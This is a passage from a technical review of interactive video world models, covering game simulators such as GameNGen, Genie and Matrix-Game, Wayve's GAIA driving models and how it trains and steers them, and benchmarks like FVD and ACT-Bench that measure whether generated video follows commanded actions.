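| Near | 20.94 | 20.20 |
| Middle | 20.21 | 16.50 |
| Far | 17.51 | 15.39 |

Random play rarely gets beyond the first rooms, so the model trained on it does worse than the model trained on the agent's play at middle distances from the start. Both models do poorly far from the start. The trained agent never explored all of the game either, and Valevski and colleagues report wrong behaviour in the places it missed.

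Valevski and colleagues showed ten raters short clips of the real game and the simulation side by side and asked which was real. The raters chose correctly 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips. In 150 further comparisons, using 3-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50% of the time. If 150 is the total number of judgements, chance alone could move that result by about eight percentage points either way. The raters therefore showed no sign of finding the simulation easier to spot after minutes of play, but the test is too small to detect a modest difference.

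The clips tested how the game looks to a spectator. The raters did not choose the actions, so they could not turn round to check a room or fire at a wall to see what happened. No clip was longer than the model's 3.2-second history. In a clip from the tenth minute, a rater could see that the picture had degraded but could not know whether the door in view was open in the second minute. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the system's weaknesses, could often tell the model from the real game after a few seconds of playing.

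### Where the game's state is kept

Like other conventional simulators, a game program draws its picture from stored facts, such as the player's health. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the action game *Black Myth: Wukong* as an example. When the player presses the attack key, the program checks the player's stamina and whether the boss is currently vulnerable, applies the combat rules, and then draws the result. DIAMOND and GameNGen don't store such facts. Their only information about the game comes from the recent frames and the patterns they learned in training.

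*DOOM* suits this design unusually well because it displays health, ammunition and weapons at the bottom of the screen. GameNGen can copy this information from frame to frame and so retain it for minutes with only a 3.2-second window. It infers other information, such as whether the player has probably cleared an area of enemies, from clues like the ammunition count. These inferences go wrong when a person plays differently from the agent. The agent usually fired when enemies were present, so GameNGen learned that shots and enemies occur together but not which causes which, and it may produce an enemy if a player keeps shooting at nothing.

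In many games, the same blow may kill an enemy or only wound it, depending on health that the screen does not show. Li and colleagues conclude that models of this kind capture a game's rules only as correlations between pixels. They also find that interaction in the newer real-time systems is still mostly moving and looking around, which does little to test whether a model has learned the rules. To help others train models that track state, they recorded over 90 hours of *Black Myth: Wukong* together with the game's internal values.

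### Oasis and the Genie models

In autumn 2024, Decart and Etched released Oasis, which generates a *Minecraft*-like world in real time from keyboard and mouse input. Anyone with a Chrome browser could play it, so its flaws quickly became apparent. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground produced an entirely new world. This presumably has the same cause as DIAMOND's wall problem, since a screen full of blue sky fits any location. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3* also mentions that Oasis had trouble remembering the layout of its levels.

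Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds from a prompt rather than simulating one particular game. Genie 2, announced in December 2024, turned an image into a world to explore and could redraw some places correctly after the player had looked away. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025), it generates a world from a text prompt at 720p and 24 frames per second. Like DIAMOND, it generates each new part of the video from what came before. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a company researcher explains that the model itself generates details such as rain, reflections and a rolling ball, with no game engine running in the background.

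Google has not published how it trained Genie 3 or how much computing power the model needs. DeepMind announced that interactions could last a few minutes, and it also disclosed several limits, which The Decoder lists in *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. The range of actions was small, simulations with several agents were unreliable, and readable text appeared only if the prompt contained it. The public could first test the model in January 2026, when Google opened it to paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds* reports that this version stopped after 60 seconds and sometimes responded slowly to controls. It also lacked a feature from the original preview that let users change the world with a text prompt while exploring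 it.

Google announced Genie 4 in late October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. This doubling holds only against the 60-second public version of Genie 3, since Google had already claimed minutes of consistency when it first announced that model. Genie 4 generates sound and dialogue, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing. A separate Gemini model splits a complicated request into smaller steps, monitors the generated scene and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes, so the video model does less of the work of keeping events in order. At launch, only testers selected by Google had access, with subscribers to follow within weeks. Google says longer sessions can still contain visual inconsistencies.

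Outsiders can play with these worlds, but they cannot remove a component of the model to see what it contributes or train the same design on different data. Google's demonstrations show that a model can generate varied, responsive worlds at high resolution, but not how often it fails.

### Matrix-Game 3.0 and LingBot-World-Infinity

Two open models from 2026 provide more to examine. The company Skywork AI built Matrix-Game 3.0, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Game 3.0*, explain its construction and speed. Its training data come from three sources:

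- Automated characters explore more than 1,000 scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. The program records the exact camera position and key presses with every frame.
- Software plays and records commercial games. It works out the movement keys from how the character moved.
- Four collections of real video add natural light and camera motion. They include indoor tours, city walks, driving and drone footage.

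The 5-billion-parameter version generates 720p video at up to 40 frames per second on nine graphics processors (GPUs), eight for the diffusion model and one for decoding. Wang and colleagues took out one optimisation at a time and measured the speed again:

| Configuration | Frames per second |
|---|---|
| Full system | about 40 |
| Without lower-precision arithmetic in the diffusion model | 27.38 |
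| Without the smaller decoder | 25.79 |
| Without the memory search on the GPU | 6.60 |

The memory search matters most because the system looks through its earlier frames for views that overlap with the one it is about to generate, and the number of stored frames grows as play continues. Calculating the overlap exactly on a CPU is slow, so the GPU version tests a sample of points instead.

The smaller decoder is faster but loses some picture quality. It decodes 17 frames in 0.13 seconds, while the original takes 0.76 seconds, which alone would limit the system to about 22 frames per second. The smaller decoder's reconstructions have a PSNR of 31.14, compared with 33.79 for the original, so the typical pixel error rises from about 5 brightness levels to about 7.

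A game can run at a high frame rate and still respond slowly to a key press. Matrix-Game 3.0 generates ten latent frames together, each of which decodes to several video frames. Because all ten influence one another, the model must receive the actions for the whole group before it starts generating, and a key press in the middle of a group can take effect only in the next one. Li and colleagues distinguish this control delay from the delay before an action's consequences. The control delay should be as short as possible, but a sword blow that lands the instant the player presses the key looks wrong, and faster generation does not correct its timing.

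Wang and colleagues measured speed, but they support their claim of consistent minute-long worlds with example videos. In some, the camera retraces its path and the same buildings reappear.

Robbyant makes the boldest claim about duration for its model LingBot-World-Infinity. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, trained it on first-person video, recordings from games and Unreal Engine, and a large amount of web video. The main model has 14 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.3 billion runs on a single GPU. Anyone can download both. Gao and colleagues report 720p at 60 frames per second, but they reach those figures with a second network that enlarges each picture and inserts new frames between the generated ones. The inserted frames make motion smoother but don't make the controls respond sooner, because the system needs the later frame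 before it can fill the gap.

The system accepts camera movements and text as actions. A vision-language model, which reads images and writes text, proposes events based on the current scene, such as an attack or a change in the weather, and assigns each one to a key. When the player presses that key, the video model generates what the text describes. This allows far more kinds of action than a fixed set of controls, but no rule determines whether an attack succeeds or how much damage it does. Instead, the two networks generate a plausible outcome.

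To demonstrate stability, Gao and colleagues generated a single 60-minute session and reported no visible loss of quality. The session passes through 20 scenarios averaging three minutes each, so it shows that image quality can hold for an hour, but not that a single place stays consistent that long. They compared the model with Genie 3 and others using sample frames, without scores. They call the generated world drift-free, but acknowledge in their limitations section that characters can change in appearance and that the art style may gradually shift. Objects sometimes pass through each other.

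The LingBot model usually regenerates a place from scratch once it has left the context window, as its developers acknowledge and as Alonso and colleagues expected in 2024. The model has about 37 times as many parameters as DIAMOND's Counter-Strike model, and its picture is clearly better and more stable, but the added size has not enabled it to remember places reliably. Matrix-Game 3.0 addresses the problem with a different design that searches through earlier frames.

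| System | Training data | Picture | Frames per second | Duration claimed or shown | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND (Counter-Strike) | 87 hours of human play on one map | 280 × 150 | 10, on one RTX 3090 | hundreds of frames | code and playable model |
| GameNGen | 70 million examples, from an agent's play | 320 × 240 | 20, on one TPU | several minutes | videos |
| Genie 3 | not published | 720p | 24 | a few minutes; 60 seconds for subscribers | paid subscription |
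| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Unreal scenes, commercial games, real video | 720p | up to 40, on nine GPUs | minute-long sequences | open model |
| LingBot-World-Infinity | first-person video, games, web video | 720p, after enlargement | 60, with inserted frames | one hour | open model |

The speeds were measured on different hardware, so they are not a ranking of the models. Matrix-Game 3.0 generates about ten times as many pixels per second per processor as DIAMOND, but part of that difference comes from newer and more expensive chips.

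### Counter-Strike 2

Developers have since collected far more data from *Counter-Strike 2*, the 2023 successor to the game that DIAMOND simulated. The game saves each match as a replay file, from which a program can redraw any player's view and extract the exact controls. Reka, an AI company, used professional matches to build RekaCS2-10k, a collection of more than 10,000 hours. *EgoCS-400K* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another collection of about the same size from *Counter-Strike 2* and its predecessors. It covers 13 maps and includes all ten players' viewpoints in each round, along with the game's internal state. Each collection holds over a hundred times as much play as DIAMOND had, so developers can test whether more data fixes the mid-air jump and the drift in quiet corners. Professional play still leaves gaps, because skilled players have little reason to visit places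 that do not help them win.

Some of the new work changes how the controls enter the model. In DIAMOND, an action can affect every part of the picture. *SCOPE* (2026) applies actions pixel by pixel in a shooter model, so that firing changes only the regions it should affect. *World-in-Context* (2026) describes a model with separate inputs for firing, crouching and walking slowly. The researchers trained it on a small part of *Dust II* and then started it from pictures of other maps and of realistic scenes. In their examples, the muzzle flash and the lowered view appeared correctly, which shows that the effects of the controls carry over to new surroundings. However, a model trained on only one map has no information about the unseen parts of another.

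Other models put several players in one world and have to keep each player's view consistent with what the others do. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) mentions Solaris, which learned from synchronised recordings of two *Minecraft* players. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) introduces MIRA, a model with about a billion parameters that simulates the car-football game *Rocket League*. Its developers released the data, code and a live demonstration, and designed tests of physical behaviour as well as appearance.

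MIRA's published code allowed a hobbyist to build a Counter-Strike model on a home computer. In *CS2Dream*, Byrne (2026) trained a 12.5-million-parameter model on three matches from Reka's collection, using a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The model, which anyone can download, generates 16-frame clips of 288 by 512 pixels for playback at 24 frames per second. The pictures are blurry, and they turn into generic wall texture or darken soon after the real frames end.

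To test control, Byrne also compared a rollout in which the player holds the forward key with one in which the player does nothing, and measured the average difference between their pixels. It was between 0.025 and 0.037 and grew over the clip, which he took as a sign that the model responds to its inputs. The growth is weak evidence, because even a tiny initial difference can compound during a rollout without any further influence from the keys. The test also doesn't measure direction, so a model that moved the player backwards would pass just as easily, and Byrne says the pictures are too poor to confirm by eye that "forward" means forward.

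## GAIA-2: how a driving model is built, steered and measured

Developers can teach a game model to handle bad play by recording an agent that plays badly, as GameNGen's developers did. On public roads, recording bad driving is dangerous, and the worst cases are very rare. In its launch announcement for GAIA-2, carried by Automotive World, Wayve estimated that US drivers have about one crash every 535,000 miles and that 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. By those figures, a car hits a tree about once every 836 million miles. Wayve, which develops driving software, built the GAIA models to generate video of both ordinary and dangerous situations for training and testing that software.

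### From discrete tokens to continuous latents

GAIA-1, from 2023, uses diffusion only in its final stage. Its world model works more like IRIS, the Atari agent that predicts discrete codes one after another. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, describe three networks:

1. A tokenizer with 0.3 billion parameters turns each frame of 288 by 512 pixels into a grid of 18 by 32 tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 codes.
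2. A transformer with 6.5 billion parameters predicts the 576 tokens of the next frame one at a time. Its inputs are the earlier tokens, a text description, and the car's speed and curvature, which is how sharply it is turning.
3. A diffusion model with 2.6 billion parameters turns the tokens into video.

GAIA-1 has 9 billion parameters in total (Wayve, 2023). To keep the sequences short, its transformer works at 6.25 frames per second and receives at most 26 frames, or about four seconds of video. The diffusion model then adds frames in between to reach 25 per second. Even so, each second of video takes 3,600 sequential token predictions, and GAIA-1 could not generate video in real time.

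When Hu and colleagues always chose the most likely next token, the video got stuck in a repeating loop. When they sampled from all 8,192 tokens, they sometimes got a very unlikely one, and all later tokens built on it. They settled on sampling only from the most likely tokens, for example the top 50.

GAIA-1 learned from 4,700 hours of driving that Wayve recorded in London between 2019 and 2023. Most of that driving is routine, so the team sampled unusual places, weather and manoeuvres more often. If a category made up a share p of the recordings, each of its examples had a sampling weight proportional to 1/√p. Two categories that made up 90% and 10% of the recordings would supply 75% and 25% of the training examples.

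The evidence for GAIA-1 consisted almost entirely of example videos. Some ran for minutes. In others, the researchers steered the car out of its lane, which they say the expert drivers in the training data never did, and in one of these an oncoming vehicle moved to avoid a collision. Their main numerical result was that they could predict the full model's loss on roads outside the training set from models with between a tenth and a ten-thousandth of its parameters. That loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. This suggests that a larger model would predict tokens better, but it doesn't establish how accurately the video responds to steering.

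In *GAIA-2*, published in March 2025, Russell, Hu and colleagues replaced GAIA-1's discrete codes with continuous latents, which they say make motion smoother and reconstructions more accurate. They also argue that predicting tokens in sequence is slow and lets errors accumulate, whereas diffusion can generate a whole stretch of video in parallel. Speed matters more when a model has to generate several camera views. With GAIA-1's tokenizer, two seconds of video from five cameras at GAIA-2's resolution would require about 100,000 tokens, generated one after another. However, GAIA-2 loses the protection against accumulating errors that rounding to discrete codes provides. Russell and colleagues published no experiment comparing the two kinds of latent on the same data.

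### Compressing video 384 times

GAIA-2's tokenizer takes 24 frames from one camera, each 448 by 960 pixels with three colour values per pixel:

24 × 448 × 960 × 3 = 30,965,760 numbers

The encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 32 and time by a factor of 8. That leaves 3 time steps, each a grid of 14 by 30 positions with 64 numbers at every position:

3 × 14 × 30 × 64 = 80,640 numbers

GAIA-2's tokenizer reduces the number of values needed to represent a video by a factor of 384. GAIA-1's tokenizer had a compression factor of about 470, but that figure counts bits, so the two are not comparable. If GAIA-2 stores each latent number in 16 bits, its compression factor in bits is 192.

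More typical latent diffusion models shrink height and width by only 8 and keep about 16 numbers per position. With that compression, one GAIA-2 frame would need 6,720 positions instead of 420. The computation a transformer needs depends mostly on the number of positions, so using fewer positions with more numbers in each makes generation faster and uses less memory.

The drawback is that 64 numbers have to describe a square of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames, or 24,576 colour values. A distant traffic light ten pixels tall shares its 64 numbers with everything else in the square, and it may change colour within the 0.32 seconds that eight frames last at 25 frames per second. DIAMOND's developers warned about compression because of details like this. Russell and colleagues show example reconstructions but report no score for how well small objects are preserved.

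The encoder processes each group of eight frames separately, but the decoder reconstructs all 24 frames together so that motion continues smoothly between groups. The tokenizer learns to reproduce the pixels and to make its latents resemble the features of DINOv2, a network that learned to represent image content without human labels. Matching these features pushes the latents to encode what is in the scene as well as its colours. In a final stage, the decoder trains against a second network that scores how real the video looks.

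### The transformer and its loss

The world model is a transformer with 8.4 billion parameters. It trains on 48 frames at a time from each of 5 cameras. The tokenizer turns each camera's frames into 6 latent time steps of 14 × 30 tokens, so the input contains 6 × 5 × 14 × 30 = 12,600 tokens.

A transformer works by attention, in which each token gathers information from others according to learned weights. If every token attended to every other, one layer would compute about 159 million weights. GAIA-2 instead uses one operation to connect all positions and cameras within a time step, and another to connect the same position across time steps. Together they need about 26.5 million weights, a sixth as many. Attention between cameras lets the model draw a car consistently when it appears at the edge of two views.

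Training uses the straight-line flow matching of Lipman and colleagues, with the same squared error on the velocity. In each clip, zero to five latents stay clean as context and the rest are mixed with noise. The network predicts the velocity only for the noisy latents, using the context, the actions and the other controls.

Let τ be the share of real video in the mixture. GAIA-2's training program samples τ from a distribution with two peaks. It draws a number z from one of two normal distributions and sets τ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies between 0 and 1.

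| Share of training examples | Mean of z | Standard deviation of z | Median τ | Range of the middle two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.87 |
| 20% | −3.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

The larger group of training examples has light to moderate noise, and from it the network learns to refine a picture whose layout is already visible. The smaller group is almost pure noise, so the network must infer the layout and motion from the context and the controls. Russell and colleagues say this teaches it spatial structure, the motion of the ego vehicle and the paths of other objects. With the larger group alone, only about 4% of examples would contain less than 12% real video. Adding the smaller group raises that share to about 20%.

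Wayve trained the model for 460,000 steps on 256 H100 GPUs, with a batch of 256 clips per step. That is about 118 million training examples drawn from roughly 25 million clips, so each clip was used four or five times on average.

The clips last two seconds each and come from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, where Wayve recorded them between 2019 and 2024. They total at most 13,900 hours, about three times as much as GAIA-1's data. Each clip contains video from several cameras. The vehicles included three car models and two types of van, with five or six cameras each, in varying positions. Wayve balanced combinations of conditions as well as single ones, so that the data would include enough rainy nights, for example, as well as enough rain and enough night driving. It also kept entire areas out of the training data for evaluation, so scores on those areas measure how well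 the model performs on unfamiliar streets, but not in an unfamiliar country.

### Steering the generated scene

GAIA-2 accepts seven kinds of control, which enter the transformer in three ways.

| Control | What it specifies | How it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Action | speed and curvature of the ego vehicle | rescales and shifts the signals of every token |
| 3D boxes | position, orientation, size and type of other road users | cross-attention |
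| Metadata | country, weather, time of day, speed limit, lanes, crossings, traffic lights, junction type | cross-attention |
| CLIP embedding | general content of the scene, from an image or text | cross-attention |
| Scenario embedding | summary of a driving situation | cross-attention |
| Camera geometry | lens properties, position and angle of each camera | added to the latents in every block |
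| Timestamps | time of each frame relative to the present | added to the latents in every block |

In cross-attention, each video token gathers information from the list of controls, with learned weights that determine how much each control affects it. This suits a box, which affects one part of the picture. A change in speed or steering moves everything in view, so GAIA-2 feeds the action directly to every token through adaptive layer normalisation, similar to the method DIAMOND uses for its actions. Russell and colleagues found that the model followed actions more accurately this way than through cross-attention, but give no figures.

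**Speed and curvature.** Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so it ranges from about 0.0001 per metre on a nearly straight road to 0.1 on a turn with a radius of ten metres. Dividing by the maximum would squeeze ordinary bends into a tiny part of the scale. GAIA-2 applies a logarithm first:

sign(y) · log(1 + s|y|) / log(1 + s|y_max|)

For curvature, s is 1,000. A bend with a radius of one kilometre becomes 0.15, where simple division would give 0.01, and one with a radius of 100 metres becomes 0.52. For speed, s is 3.6, which converts metres per second to kilometres per hour. These inputs describe how the car moves, not what the driver does with the pedals and wheel. To test software that issues braking commands, an engineer needs a separate vehicle model to work out the resulting speed, for example on a wet road.

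**Boxes for other road users.** The boxes in the training data come from an object detector that Wayve retrained on its own recordings, so the data includes the detector's mistakes. Wayve projects each 3D box into the camera image and describes it with 13 numbers. During training, some of these numbers and some entire boxes are randomly left out, so that a user can specify, for example, a car's position but not its orientation and let the model fill in the rest. Because the model has therefore learned from many clips in which vehicles were visible without a box, supplying a single box may not produce an otherwise empty road. No labels link a box in one time step to a box in the next, so GAIA-2 has to infer whether they belong to the same car.

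**Metadata and embeddings.** The metadata are categories, so a user can request a pedestrian crossing but not set its position. For anything outside those categories, GAIA-2 uses CLIP, a network that converts images and text into the same kind of numerical summary, called an embedding. GAIA-2 trains on CLIP embeddings of video frames, but a user generating video can instead supply the embedding of a written phrase, such as a description of a coastal road. Scenario embeddings come from one of Wayve's own driving models and summarise the car's movement, the road layout and the arrangement of other vehicles. Given the embedding of a real overtaking manoeuvre, GAIA-2 can generate new versions of it in other weather or from another vehicle's cameras.

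The camera inputs let GAIA-2 generate the same kind of scene as seen from a sports car, an SUV or a van. The training data contain many camera arrangements because Wayve changed its camera positions over the years.

During training, the program drops each control with 80% probability and all of them together in a further 10% of cases. Most training clips therefore come with only a few controls, so a user can specify any subset. Dropping controls also makes guidance possible, because the network learns to generate video with and without each one.

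### Four ways to generate, and guidance for rare scenes

GAIA-2 can generate video in four ways:

- **From scratch.** The program starts with pure noise in all the latents and relies on the controls alone.
- **From context.** It keeps the latents of existing frames and generates those that follow.
- **Inpainting.** It masks part of a video and regenerates only that part, for example to insert a pedestrian whose position a box specifies.
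- **Scene editing.** It adds some noise to the latents of a real video, then removes it under new controls. Partial noise erases fine detail but leaves the overall layout, so a sunny drive can become a snowy one while the car follows the same path.

GAIA-2 uses 50 denoising steps in each generation mode. In training, 70% of examples were generation from scratch, 20% generation from context and 10% inpainting. Scene editing needs no training of its own because it starts partway along the path from noise to data.

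For unusual scenes, the developers turn on classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the controls and one without them, and the program exaggerates the difference. In the usual formula, the result is

prediction without + w · (prediction with − prediction without)

where w is the guidance scale. Suppose that one number in the prediction is 1.0 without the controls and 1.2 with them. A scale of 2 gives 1.4, and a scale of 20 gives 5.0. GAIA-2 uses no guidance by default and scales from 2 to 20 for difficult cases, such as an unusual arrangement of vehicles. When a box specifies where a vehicle should be, the program can apply guidance only to that part of the picture, leaving the rest undisturbed.

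Guidance makes videos follow the controls more closely but reduces their variety, as Hu and colleagues noted for GAIA-1. A large guidance scale also pushes the result well beyond what the network predicts from its data. GAIA-2 therefore extrapolates furthest in the scenes that engineers most want from a simulator, which are also the scenes where they have the fewest recordings to check it against.

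### One second of history

When GAIA-2 continues a video, it receives three latents of context, which cover 24 frames. That is 0.8 to 1.2 seconds of video, at frame rates from 30 down to 20 per second. The model trained on windows of six latents, so each round of generation can add up to three more, or about another second. The program then moves the window forward and repeats the process.

A one-minute video at 25 frames per second would take about 62 rounds, or 3,100 passes through the transformer. After the first round, the context consists entirely of generated video, so errors can accumulate from round to round.

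The short context also limits what information the model can use. If a pedestrian spends two seconds behind a parked van, no frame in the context shows them. The model may still generate a pedestrian stepping out, because people sometimes do, but it has no record of this one. A traffic light that turned red two seconds ago also looks the same in the context as one that has been red for forty, so the model cannot time the change to green.

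The surround cameras help keep some objects in the context. A cyclist whom the car has just passed moves from the front camera to the side and then the rear, and stays in the context as long as one of them has a clear view. A developer can also keep supplying boxes for objects that should reappear, but a separate program then has to track them. GAIA-1 had up to four seconds of history, though from a single camera. GAIA-2's five cameras and higher resolution use up much of the room that a longer history would need.

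Compressing time also delays control, because GAIA-2 must generate at least one latent, or eight frames, at a time. As in Matrix-Game 3.0, a new action has to wait for the next group of frames. At 25 frames per second, a brake command could take effect up to 0.32 seconds late, and a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels 4.4 metres in that time. If the program generates three latents per round, the delay could approach a second.

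### What Wayve measured

Russell and colleagues evaluated picture quality, motion and how closely the videos followed the boxes. For picture quality they used FID and the Fréchet DINO Distance (FDD), which applies the same formula to features from DINOv2. FDD works on images of 448 by 952 pixels, while FID shrinks them to 299 by 299. FDD also fluctuated less than FID and kept improving for longer during training, which makes it more useful for comparing versions of a model from late in training.

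They measured motion with the Fréchet Video Motion Distance (FVMD), which tracks points through each clip and compares their movement in real and generated video. They found that it matched people's judgements of consistency over time better than FVD did. All three metrics are Fréchet distances, so none of them measures whether the video follows the controls.

The researchers tested directly whether generated objects matched the boxes. A separate network, OneFormer, marked the pixels that belonged to each type of object in the generated video. The researchers then compared those regions with the projected boxes, dividing the area of overlap by the total area covered by either. Suppose a box covers 6,000 pixels and a generated car fills 4,500 of them without going outside. The score is 4,500 / 6,000, or 0.75, even though the car is exactly where it should be, because cars are not rectangular.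 The measure can therefore show whether one version of the model follows boxes better than another, but even a perfect model would score below 1.

All of these scores come from 1,024 samples, which Russell and colleagues acknowledge is a small and noisy set. They plotted the scores during training, and every measure improved. They did not tabulate final values or compare GAIA-2 with GAIA-1 or any other model, so the curves show that more training helped but not how good the finished model is. The validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out clips, agreed best with human preferences, but the report does not describe how the team collected those preferences.

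Every sample in this evaluation was generated from scratch, and each window lasts about two seconds, so none of the scores measures drift. The team also didn't publish scores for how accurately the video follows the requested speed and curvature, whether the five cameras agree with each other, or how driving software behaves inside the generated world. The missing score for speed and curvature matters for the model's main purpose, because driving software would use those controls in a closed loop.

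### What Wayve showed by example

On their project page, Russell and colleagues list GAIA-2's particular strengths as safety-critical scenes, new versions of recorded drives and extreme generalisation. The evidence for all three is selected videos.

In one set, the researchers gave GAIA-2 real starting frames and a sharp rightward curvature that sent the car into oncoming traffic, but left the speed unspecified. The generated car slowed as it veered, and an oncoming vehicle swerved to avoid it. In another set, high speed and a strong curvature took the car off the road into fields and woods. The researchers also used boxes to make other vehicles brake suddenly, overtake or speed through junctions.

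These videos show that the model can respond to actions that careful drivers rarely take. DIAMOND's *Counter-Strike* model applied a familiar jump in a situation where the real game ignores it. It is harder to tell whether GAIA-2's responses are right. At an illustrative average speed of 20 miles per hour, its training clips would cover about 280,000 miles, roughly half the distance in which US drivers have one crash, so the data may contain few or no collisions. Other road users nearly always avoid a crash in such recordings, so the oncoming vehicle's swerve may reflect that pattern rather than what a driver could do in the time available. A simulator with this bias would make dangerous driving software look safer than it is.

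In other examples, the researchers gave GAIA-2 only a speed profile, with no initial frames. For a car starting from rest, it generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. For a car slowing to a stop, it generated a London taxi ahead. Both scenes plausibly explain the car's motion, because the model has learned which scenes accompany an action, much as GameNGen learned that shots and enemies occur together. If driving software wrongly pulled away at a red light, the same association could make the light turn green and conceal the error. Real initial frames would reduce this risk, since they show the light as red, but the report does not test for it.

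GAIA-2's developers report that the model sometimes produces inconsistent video, particularly in long or complex scenes, and that generating video in or near real time still takes a lot of computation. They also want richer behaviour from other road users and more training data on rare and dangerous events, especially those involving people and complicated road layouts.

### GAIA-3 and later work

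Wayve launched GAIA-3 in early December 2025 as a tool for evaluating driving software. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, a tokenizer twice as large as GAIA-2's and ten times as much training data, from several continents. Its new functions follow from GAIA-2's controls. It can change what happens in a recorded scene to create a dangerous version, show the same scene through another vehicle's cameras, and vary a scene's appearance while testing how the software responds.

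Wayve made two claims about how well this works, without giving the numbers needed to judge them. It said that early studies found simulated tests closely matched real-world driving results, and that GAIA-3 had cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests to a fifth of its previous level. The rate could have fallen from 50% to 10%, or from 5% to 1%, and the announcement does not explain what makes a test fail. The close match could refer to the ranking of software versions, the rate of failures or the outcome of individual situations. Wayve does not appear to have published a technical report on GAIA-3, as it did for the model's predecessors, so outsiders do not know the model's design or the size of its context window.

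James reports that Wayve and the University of Warwick are also checking whether models of this kind are fit for safety evaluation, in a project called DriveSafeSim with UK government funding. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

GAIA-3 appears to be the latest model in the series. In 2026, Wayve opened a research unit, Wayve Labs, led by its chief scientist, Jamie Shotton. Self Driving Cars 360's *Wayve launches new AI lab* describes a programme that extends from driving to robotics and covers motion, space, causal relationships and risk. Wayve's driving software has also moved into public service. Wayve (2026) announced supervised autonomous rides with Uber in London, where GAIA-1's training data came from.

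## Picture quality and response to actions: what benchmarks show

Wayve published no score for how accurately GAIA-2 follows a requested speed or curvature, and outsiders cannot run the model to measure this. Since late 2024, several groups have measured how closely the generated car follows its commands in driving models that anyone can download. The usual scores for picture quality do not measure this, because they compare sets of videos without using the commands.

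### What FVD rewards

FVD's features come from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions in Kinetics-400 videos. Recognising an action often takes very little information about motion. Only one Kinetics category includes a saxophone, so a network that detects the instrument can label a clip "playing saxophone" whatever the musician does. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, measured how much this affects FVD.

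In a comparison of videos with steady and flickering distortions, single frames were equally bad in both sets, and FID differed by at most about 1%. The flicker raised FVD by only 3.6% on a collection of face videos and by 14% to 36% on five other collections.

They also tested whether videos with no motion could score well. They generated 16,384 clips with each of several older video generators, replaced each clip with 16 copies of its first frame, and selected 2,048 of these frozen clips to make FVD as low as possible. On time-lapse videos of the sky, the generator DIGAN scored 157 with its moving clips and 116 with the selected frozen clips. This is an easy case because clouds move slowly. On videos of human actions, selection lowered the frozen clips' score from 1,303 to 716, which was still worse than the moving clips' 562.

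Ge and colleagues kept the FVD formula but replaced I3D's features with those of VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. The result is called the content-debiased FVD, or CD-FVD. With the new features, selecting among frozen clips lowered the score by 5% to 13%, compared with 32% to 55% for I3D. They traced most of the improvement to the way the network learned. Of two networks trained on the same Kinetics videos, the one that filled in hidden parts was far more sensitive to flicker than the one that learned from action labels. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* confirms the difference by splitting the distance into components. In I3D's features, changes in appearance account for more of a flickering set's distance from real video than the flicker does, while in VideoMAE-v2's features the flicker accounts for more.

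Both versions shrink the video to a square, typically 224 by 224 pixels. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel-wide frame shrinks to about four pixels, so neither score is likely to reflect whether the pedestrian looks right.

Better video features also don't directly measure where the car goes, so *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Fréchet Trajectory Distance (FTD). A program estimates the ego vehicle's path from each video, and a network designed to predict traffic movements turns the path into features. The Fréchet formula then compares the features of generated paths with those of real ones. Videos in which the car zigzags or barely moves score badly even if every frame looks real.

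But FTD still compares the whole set of generated paths with the whole set of real ones. Suppose a model turns left when told to turn right, and right when told to turn left. If the test contains equal numbers of both turns, the generated paths as a set could match the real ones exactly, and FVD, CD-FVD and FTD could all be excellent. A test has to compare each video with its own command to detect this fault.

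### Commanding a manoeuvre and recovering the path

ACT-Bench, from the company Turing, makes that comparison. Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024), in *ACT-Bench*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Take ten frames of real front-camera video from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings.
2. Command a path, such as a left curve or a stop. The starting speed of the commanded path must be within 10 kilometres per hour of the car's real speed.
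3. Let the model generate 44 frames, or 4.4 seconds.
4. Run a separate network, the ACT-Estimator, on the generated video to recover the manoeuvre and the path, and compare both with the command.

The benchmark contains 2,286 pairs, each consisting of a clip and a commanded path, in nine categories of manoeuvre. The ACT-Estimator was trained on real nuScenes clips, which include records of the car's true motion. On 8,407 real clips outside its training set, it classified the manoeuvre correctly 94% of the time and estimated the car's path with an average error of 0.81 metres, compared with 7.52 metres for a general-purpose method for tracking camera motion.

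The simplest score is the share of videos in which the recovered manoeuvre matches the command. Path error is the average distance between the commanded and recovered positions:

(1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

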